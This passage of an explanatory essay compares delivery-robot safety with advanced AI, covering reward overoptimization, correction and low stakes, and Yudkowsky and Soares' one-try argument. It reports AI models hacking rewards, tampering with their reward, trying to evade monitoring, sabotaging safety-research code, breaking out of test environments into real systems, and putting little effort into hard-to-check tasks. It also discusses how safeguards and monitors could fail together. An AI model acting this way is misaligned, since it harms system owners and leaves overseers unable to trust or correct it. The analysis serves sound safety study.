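where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the true score climbs to 1.25 at *K* = 6.25 and is back to zero at *K* = 25. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data made the decline less severe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

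In one experiment, a more capable system did not exploit its reward more. When Gao and colleagues optimized a language model five times as large, its true score peaked at almost the same distance from its original behavior, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was about the same. Pan and colleagues, however, found that larger networks exploited their rewards more. The two results are compatible if the danger comes from how far a system moves from its original behavior, and greater ability matters when it lets the system go further or discover a new kind of action.

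*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calculates how much additional data would help. Its analysis assumes that answers have independent, normally distributed true scores and that the proxy learns from *M* pairwise comparisons. The possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the distance *K* or of log *M*, whichever is smaller. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, the system is optimizing the proxy's errors. In tests with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

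Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log *M* only from 9.2 to 13.8. A hundred times as much data therefore lets a system move only 50% further and improves the best achievable gain by about 22%. If something similar holds for robots, recording more walkers will make a moderately strong planner more reliable, but no realistic number of recordings will make an unlimited search safe.

### What frontier models do

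*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to behave badly in other tests, including by sabotaging code meant for safety research. The researchers had taught the model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other bad behavior. What the model learned apparently depended on what cheating meant in context, as well as on the reward.

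In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) followed this up at a larger scale by training a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments known to be hackable. They wanted to see what might have happened without the company's usual efforts to prevent cheating. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring. The starting model never made an unauthorized attack. But the trained model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader or no reward for misbehaving, and the researchers found no sign that it sought to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the current task. Like the corridor robot, it behaves well until bad behavior earns a higher score.

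Models that Anthropic trained in the usual way have also caused harm outside simulations. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems while working on security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in narrowly pursuing a task and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

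It is uncertain how much of this comes from reward hacking. Qi and colleagues tentatively call reward hacking in training a plausible risk factor for such incidents. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. The biased reasoning did not become more frequent during the reinforcement learning runs Anthropic examined, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it.

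### Evidence that good behavior generalizes

Models optimized this heavily do not misbehave constantly, though the proxy theorems might lead one to expect it. After finding the four incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other case as severe. When it recreated the worst incident, its newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real system. More alignment training also reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training, which is evidence that the model learned something more general than the right answers to particular tasks.

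Cheating has fallen in some other tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of one of Anthropic's reports, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of a set of impossible programming problems, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5%. When told not to cheat, Opus 4.6 still cheated on 37.5% and Mythos Preview on 20%. The newer model was evidently more responsive to what people wanted.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, 2026, rated the alignment risk of the more capable Claude Fable 5 as very low and reported nothing newly concerning in Opus 5. Six days later, the company disclosed the first three incidents, and it has since acknowledged that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) had already said that Anthropic's models behaved worse in everyday use than the company's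 reports implied. It describes models that aim to appear successful and seem to put little effort into tasks that are hard to check.

The evidence suggests that models often generalize as people intended, because they start with broad knowledge of human conduct and a roughly correct reward reinforces it. But training that repeatedly rewards something else can override this. Anthropic says reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, so a falling rate of cheating in one generation may not continue in the next.

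### Do norms limit optimization?

Shah's case for norms suggests a way to avoid this problem. A norm doesn't reward extra distance, so a robot that merely follows one has no reason to empty the corridor.

But this works only if the norm replaces the closeness penalty. If the robot still minimizes 1/*d*² and the norms only forbid certain actions, it will search for the allowed action with the lowest penalty. Suppose engineers forbid weaving. The robot might then park in the doorway, 5 meters from the nearest person, for a penalty of 0.04. One of Shah's readers raised much the same case, in which a robot standing in a doorway seems to be doing nothing, yet nobody can get out. If engineers also forbade blocking doorways, the robot would switch to the allowed action with the next lowest penalty, which is the problem Shah foresaw with norms that nobody updates.

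Engineers are unlikely to be able to write rules that anticipate everything the search might find. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), on which Shah's argument draws, compares reward functions with contracts. Contracts can't cover everything, because foreseeing every case is impossible or too expensive, so people often plan to renegotiate. The paper argues that designers should likewise assume that their rewards will always diverge somewhat from what people want.

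Following norms with superhuman skill is a different problem, because the system doesn't break or evade any rule. Among walkers, whoever reaches a gap first usually takes it. This is fair enough when walkers are about equally quick, since each gets there first about half the time. A robot that could read people's gaze and balance well enough to predict every step might reach the gap first 99 times out of 100, without pushing or coming too close. A nurse who met 50 such robots in a shift would give way to nearly all of them. People never needed a rule about how often one person may win, because their limited skill kept anyone from winning nearly every time. The irresistible speaker that one of Shah's readers imagined is another example.

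Recordings of human walkers can't reveal this problem, however well a robot learns from them. People would have to notice that the norm no longer produced fair results and replace it, perhaps with a rule that robots give way by default. They could do this fairly easily for corridors, but they would have more trouble with persuasion or negotiation, where the system may already have persuaded the people who need to object.

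### Staying close to what people do

The most common remedy is to limit how far a system's behavior can differ from a reference policy, such as a model trained to imitate people. Aouad and colleagues call this the consensus approach. It excludes the empty corridor because people almost never weave like that, and it works even if no one anticipated the weaving.

A related proposal, the quantilizer, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of humanlike actions. If one in a million humanlike paths weaves wildly, at most one in 10,000 of the best 1% does. That may be safe enough for one trip down a corridor, but an agent that made 10,000 choices, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing something equally bad, would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. The method also offers little protection against harmful things people do often, such as swerving away from anyone who looks poor.

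Statistical distance is also an imperfect measure of harm. Gao and colleagues warn that a very small but well-targeted change could alter a system's behavior substantially. In their experiments, penalizing distance had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the answers at a given distance. They noted that this result might depend on the setup.

Other remedies try to make the reward safer to optimize. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's feedback to correct a flawed proxy and proves, under its assumptions, that a system optimizing the repaired proxy does no worse than the reference policy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, a system can't do the damage if it leaves unchanged everything its reward omits, though they acknowledge that this is difficult when nobody can list those things. Their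 other solution, having people update the reward frequently, can produce steady improvement, provided the system wastes no resources, doesn't interfere with the updates and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

A crowd robot loses very little by staying close to human behavior, since hardly anyone needs a wheelchair that gets down a corridor better than a considerate person would. An advanced AI could lose much more. A model that searches for new proofs or drugs is useful because it finds things its teachers would not have found, and a tight limit on unfamiliar behavior would also exclude many of those discoveries. In mathematics, where the reward is almost exactly what people want, a proof checker can make a wide search safe, but nobody has a comparable checker for whether a hospital has treated its patients well.

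## Stakes and the chance to correct mistakes

When nobody can check a system's decisions in advance, people have to let it act, then notice and correct its mistakes. This works if no single mistake does too much harm and people can still change the system afterward. People who argue against comparing crowd robots with advanced AI usually assume that the robots meet both conditions and that advanced AI may meet neither.

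### When errors can be trained away

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behavior matters to them, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. For this to hold, AI systems must not be able to quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. If a system tries, continued retraining changes its behavior before anything irreversible happens.

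In such a setting, engineers don't have to foresee the hard cases. A robot that moves from a quiet ward to a busy emergency department may behave badly for a while, but they can train it on what happens there, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

Christiano gives this a mathematical form. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before engineers can retrain it on the results, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always did what people wanted, within the order of

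ρ*k*√*T*

The average loss per decision is then at most about ρ*k*/√*T*, which shrinks as the system keeps running. The table uses invented numbers. The worst decision causes a loss of 1, engineers retrain the system after 1,000 decisions, and the constant factor that "of the order of" leaves unspecified is 1.

| Decisions (*T*) | Bound on total loss | Bound on average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 |
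| 100 million | 10 million | 0.1 |
| 10 billion | 100 million | 0.01 |

In the first row, the bound allows the worst possible result every time, so it is useful only for a system that makes well over a million decisions. If engineers retrained after 10,000 decisions, the system would have to make more than 100 million for the bound to be useful. The bound has to cover the worst case, and real robots often improve much faster than it implies.

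Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl and small downhill steps lead to the bottom. The loss of a neural network doesn't have this shape. Christiano gives reasons to expect neural networks to behave similarly, but no proof.

The bound also assumes that engineers can score each decision correctly, at least on average. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting partly to separate the problem of finding a good objective from that of preventing rare disasters. Low stakes therefore give people time to work on how to judge comfort and whose norms count, but do not solve either problem.

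The bound becomes useless if one decision can destroy everything at stake. Suppose the 100 million decisions are worth up to 1 each, and any one of them could destroy the whole 100 million. Then ρ is 100 million, and the bound allows a loss ten million times the total at stake. The bound is also useless if a decision can stop the retraining, for example because the system copies itself to computers its developers don't control, because then *k* includes every decision still to come. Even with ρ back at 1, setting *k* to 100 million gives a bound 10,000 times the total at stake.

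### Two broken bus shelters

Chicago's delivery robots are a practical example of correcting mistakes. On March 22, 2026, a Serve Robotics robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter. Two days later, a Coco Robotics robot hit another shelter. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. Serve's robot had three sensors so that if one failed, the others would catch it, but all three failed at once. In Coco's case, dull light made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and a remote operator chose to go through the shelter to get around a post.

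Serve updated its software to slow its robots near bus shelters. Coco told its remote operators never to drive through a shelter, however clear the way looks, and gave them more training. Christiano's conditions held for these two crashes because nobody was on the other side of the glass, the failures were obvious, and both companies kept full control of their robots.

Serve responded to the problem by adding a rule for one kind of place, and Coco by giving an instruction to people. Neither company described fixing it by having its robots watch more pedestrians. Both fixes resemble the norms in Shah's proposal because they specify what not to do. They are evidence that engineers can correct a robot, but not that a robot that learns from people will correct itself.

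Serve's three sensors also show a general weakness of backup systems, which is that they can fail together. If each sensor missed one obstacle in a thousand, independently of the others, all three would miss the same obstacle only once in a billion. But clean glass can defeat several sensors at once, so failures will be far more common around it. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said that dirt and snow make a shelter easier to detect and that rain can wash the glass clear. A robot might therefore pass the same shelter safely all winter and hit it in spring. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is working on an ultrasonic sensor, which should still work when the cameras fail because sound doesn't pass through glass.

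A fleet can also repeat one mistake many times. At the end of August, several Coco robots rerouted simultaneously as they left their station and clogged a Chicago sidewalk, which the company blamed on a deployment error, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). This time the result was an inconvenience. Serve Robotics had more than 2,000 robots at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with US regulators. One software update to a fleet of that size can correct a mistake in every robot, but it can also introduce one.

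### Low stakes for whom?

On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve delivery robot repeatedly moved into his path and braked, and he ran into it. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), Serve found that the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had instead put the robot in his way. The robot then sensed him nearby and stopped completely, which the company calls its fail-safe state. Chaney was accelerating to get around it and could not avoid the collision. He said his scooter had malfunctioned ever since.

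Predicting people's movements and stopping when in doubt both helped robots in the earlier experiments. In this case, the prediction system caused the conflict, and the robot's stop then caused the impact. A person on foot can usually step around a stationary robot, but someone on a scooter needs more room and time.

Other people have reported worse injuries. News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'* (2026) reports that a delivery robot drove into Conor Shannon, a cyclist in Jersey City, breaking his shoulder and injuring his head. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reports that Anthony Jonas turned a corner in Chicago, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its flag, and that he needed stitches. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) covers a lawsuit alleging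 that a robot from another company, Starship, knocked a parking attendant to the ground in 2023. Lawsuits give only one side, but the injuries they describe are more serious than the discomfort that corridor studies measure.

A small, slow robot can make a decision that leads to a death even if it doesn't hit anyone hard, though this is presumably very rare. CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* describes a collision between a Coco robot and an ambulance carrying a patient. Nobody was injured, but the fire department had to send a second ambulance to complete the journey. A delay of that kind is harmless to most patients, but it could kill someone in cardiac arrest.

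People with disabilities face more of the risk. Living Streets, the British group campaigning for a ban, warns that white canes and guide dogs do not reliably detect delivery robots. If the pavement is too narrow for a wheelchair and a robot to pass, the wheelchair user may have no dropped kerb nearby to get around the blockage. Girma (2020), who is deafblind, describes waiting for a robot to back up when it would not move. She quotes Ackerman, a wheelchair user who had climbed a kerb in a panic because she was afraid to stay in the street. Girma's standoff came six months after Ackerman published her account, so a public complaint had not prevented another incident.

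Whether stakes are low depends on whose losses count. One blocked curb ramp is a data point to a company with a thousand robots, but it may be the most dangerous moment of the year for the person left in the road. Retraining the robots to reduce average delay can make her position worse. Suppose that 1 pedestrian in 100 uses a wheelchair, and that a bolder way of driving saves each of the others 1 unit of delay but adds 50 units for the wheelchair user. Average delay falls by 0.49 units, so a system trained on that average would adopt the bolder driving.

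Robots may also help some of the people they endanger. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Coco would share its robots' records of sidewalk hazards, such as fallen scooters and construction, with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. This could make many walks safer, but it won't help someone when a robot blocks their way unless the app also includes the robots' positions.

### What a million miles can show

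Individual accounts don't show how often such injuries happen. After the shelter crash, Coco's head of government relations, Carl Hansen, told Government Technology that it was the first collision with a structure of that kind in more than one million miles of deliveries. That figure comes from the company and does not cover collisions with people.

Even as a rate for structures, it is imprecise. One event in a million miles is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from one per 40 million miles to between five and six per million miles. Chicago's permits require the companies to report injuries, and according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026), two city departments review monthly reports from them. In March, a resident, Josh Robertson, was still petitioning for the city to release safety and accessibility data. He has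 also collected about 850 accounts of collisions, injuries and obstruction through an online form. Calculating a rate from these accounts would require the number of miles driven and a way to check the accounts.

To judge the stakes, a city would need to know how often serious injuries happen. Suppose an ordinary rude pass does 1 unit of harm and a serious injury does 100,000. Christiano's bound then allows an enormous loss, because ρ is 100,000. But if serious injuries happen once in 10 million encounters, they add only 0.01 units to the average harm per encounter. If they happen once in 10,000, they add 10 units, which is more than the harm from everything else the robot does.

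Showing that serious injuries are rare takes a long time. For a company to be 95% confident that they occur less than once in a million miles, its robots would have to drive about 3 million miles without one. A thousand robots driving 10 miles a day each would need 300 days. The company would probably update the robots' software many times during that period, and each update would make the earlier miles weaker evidence about the current robots. Engineers would take much longer to correct a fault that injures someone once a year than one that makes a robot pass too close to people every day, even though the robot is small and its mistakes are visible.

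The stakes also change as companies make robots faster and give them more to do. Serve and Coco told CBS News that their robots cannot exceed 5 miles per hour, but Serve's annual report gives a top speed of 11 miles per hour for its newest model. At that speed, a robot would have almost five times as much energy in a collision as one of the same weight moving at 5. In January 2026, Serve bought Diligent Robotics, whose Moxi robots carry medications and lab samples around hospitals, use elevators and enter areas secured by badge readers. Even if Moxi passes people as gently as the Freiburg wheelchair, it could do far more harm by delivering a drug late or to the wrong ward than by passing someone clumsily.

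AI companies plan for much larger losses than one linen robot could plausibly cause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest case against relying on correction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can learn from their mistakes while AI systems are too weak to defeat human control, but that a system may eventually become so capable that people could not stop it if it had the wrong aims. The methods used to align that system would have to work the first time, because nobody could fix them afterward.

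The argument also depends on the claim that success with weaker systems would not carry over to the decisive one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the decisive system would be in a new situation, with options that no earlier system had. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe on the ground for years, but conditions in space are different, and they can't bring the probe back when something breaks. They also think developers understand too little about how modern AI systems work to predict what will change.

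As with the porter and the loudspeaker, a difference in aims may not show until a system has new options. If that difference then leads to something irreversible, people will discover it too late to correct the mistake.

Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky in 2022, accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the idea that they can't learn much from experiments and failures before then. Developers could learn by deploying a system gradually, with few powers and few users at first, so that early mistakes do little harm. They could also learn from weaker systems, which may show the same faults in a milder form, as they have with reward hacking. And they could test each system repeatedly in simulated situations where it would gain by misbehaving.

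All of these replies depend on faults becoming visible in time. Suppose that each new generation of AI has a 5% chance of a fault that would cause a disaster, and that developers repair every fault they find:

| Share of faults found in time | Chance of disaster over ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 90% | 5% |

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement between the two sides. Someone who thinks dangerous faults will appear early and in a recognizable form will expect to be near the bottom row. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the share to fall as systems become more capable, because a capable system with the wrong aims has reason to behave well until misbehavior would succeed. Evaluation awareness already makes such behavior harder to rule out.

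Gradual deployment has a similar limit. A hospital can give an AI system access to one ward and extend it after a good month, much as Chicago let the robots into a few neighborhoods. This keeps the stakes low as long as the hospital decides when to extend access, but a system that could extend its own access could bypass that decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue convincingly about what follows a failure on the critical try, but much less convincingly about how likely that failure is. The likelihood depends on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over, and nobody has measured that for systems much more capable than today's.

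### Pauses and incidents in 2026

AI companies have had to correct serious mistakes this year. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic disclosed its own incidents soon afterward.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and as of August 18 it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It also tightened the separation between its research systems and the internet, and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at or above a certain capability.

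Under these rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, its teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An AI agent that acts once every 10 seconds would take 360 actions in that hour, and a thousand such agents would take 360,000. In the Caltech cafeteria, an operator within a few meters could stop the robot almost at once. In Christiano's terms, the delay *k* is far longer for the AI agents, even without counting the time needed to retrain them.

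OpenAI had to pause again from September 20 to October 1. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is much faster than an hour, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something gives the order.

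These events partly support the replies to Yudkowsky and Soares. The systems gave warnings, the company acted on them, and it proved possible to stop frontier training for days at a time. In another example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company suspended access and used the failures to build new tests, which is the kind of correction gradual deployment is meant to allow.

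But the existing tests had missed those failures, and the July incident affected other companies before OpenAI stopped it. A second containment failure followed about a month after OpenAI announced stronger controls. Halting a model also doesn't undo what it has already done in someone else's systems. And if a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), it can't halt the copies that other people run.

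Every successful correction so far has involved systems that people could still stop. Yudkowsky and Soares expect correction to work at this stage, so the events of 2026 do little to refute them. METR's reviewers likewise attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to the models' limited capabilities. The year's events do show that developers sometimes respond to warnings at considerable expense. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

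Like Serve's sensors, OpenAI's safeguards could fail together. The company relies on monitoring, alignment training and security measures to back one another up, and it expects AI models to do most of the security work soon. If the models doing the monitoring share a blind spot with the models they monitor, the same problem could get past several safeguards. Protection would then depend on having some safeguards that fail for different reasons, just as an ultrasonic sensor can detect glass that optical sensors miss.

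One way to rely less on correction is to demand better evidence beforehand. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls this an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate. The space probe comparison suggests the same approach, since engineers can't repair a probe after launch and so put more effort into gathering evidence before it.

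Competition makes a voluntary pause harder to repeat. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, and it wants several labs to adopt the same thresholds. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a lab would pass it.

Governments can also make a developer stop. Chicago's robot trial will end after May 2027 unless the City Council acts to continue it, so the companies, not their critics, have to win a decision. AI developers in the European Union face no such expiry date, so the authorities have to open a case. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, over agents that had left their test environments. That is about five months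 after the July incident. A regulator can take that long over a broken bus shelter without much harm, but so slow a response would be of little use against a system that could do irreversible damage within a day.

### Harm in small steps

Christiano thought AI could be dangerous even when the stakes were low. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still cause a great deal of trouble there if people didn't understand what it was doing. The situation would deteriorate through many small steps that people couldn't understand, rather than through one sudden takeover.

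Something like this could happen in a hospital if an AI system gradually took over its scheduling, ordering and record-keeping. Suppose the system makes one small improvement a day, and each one reduces the staff's remaining ability to run the hospital without it by 0.1%. After 1,000 days, they would have only about 37% of that ability left. Each change would have received a good score because it saved time, and reversing any one of them would restore almost none of the lost ability. By then the hospital might be unable to switch the system off for long enough to correct it.

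Frequent retraining would not prevent this, because the changes would still score well and engineers would keep taking them for improvements. The fault lies in the scoring, which Christiano's bound assumes is sound. A commenter on his essay later argued that existing techniques had largely solved the low-stakes problem, leaving sudden and irreversible acts as the main danger. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its flattering update to GPT-4o fits that view, since users noticed the change within days, but a slower drift would have been harder to notice.

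Sidewalk robots could cause a milder version of the same problem. Each new robot adds only a little obstruction, but a wheelchair user may eventually start avoiding a street with too many of them. She then disappears from the robots' recordings, so the average encounter on that street seems to improve. To find out what happened, the city would have to ask people who no longer go there.
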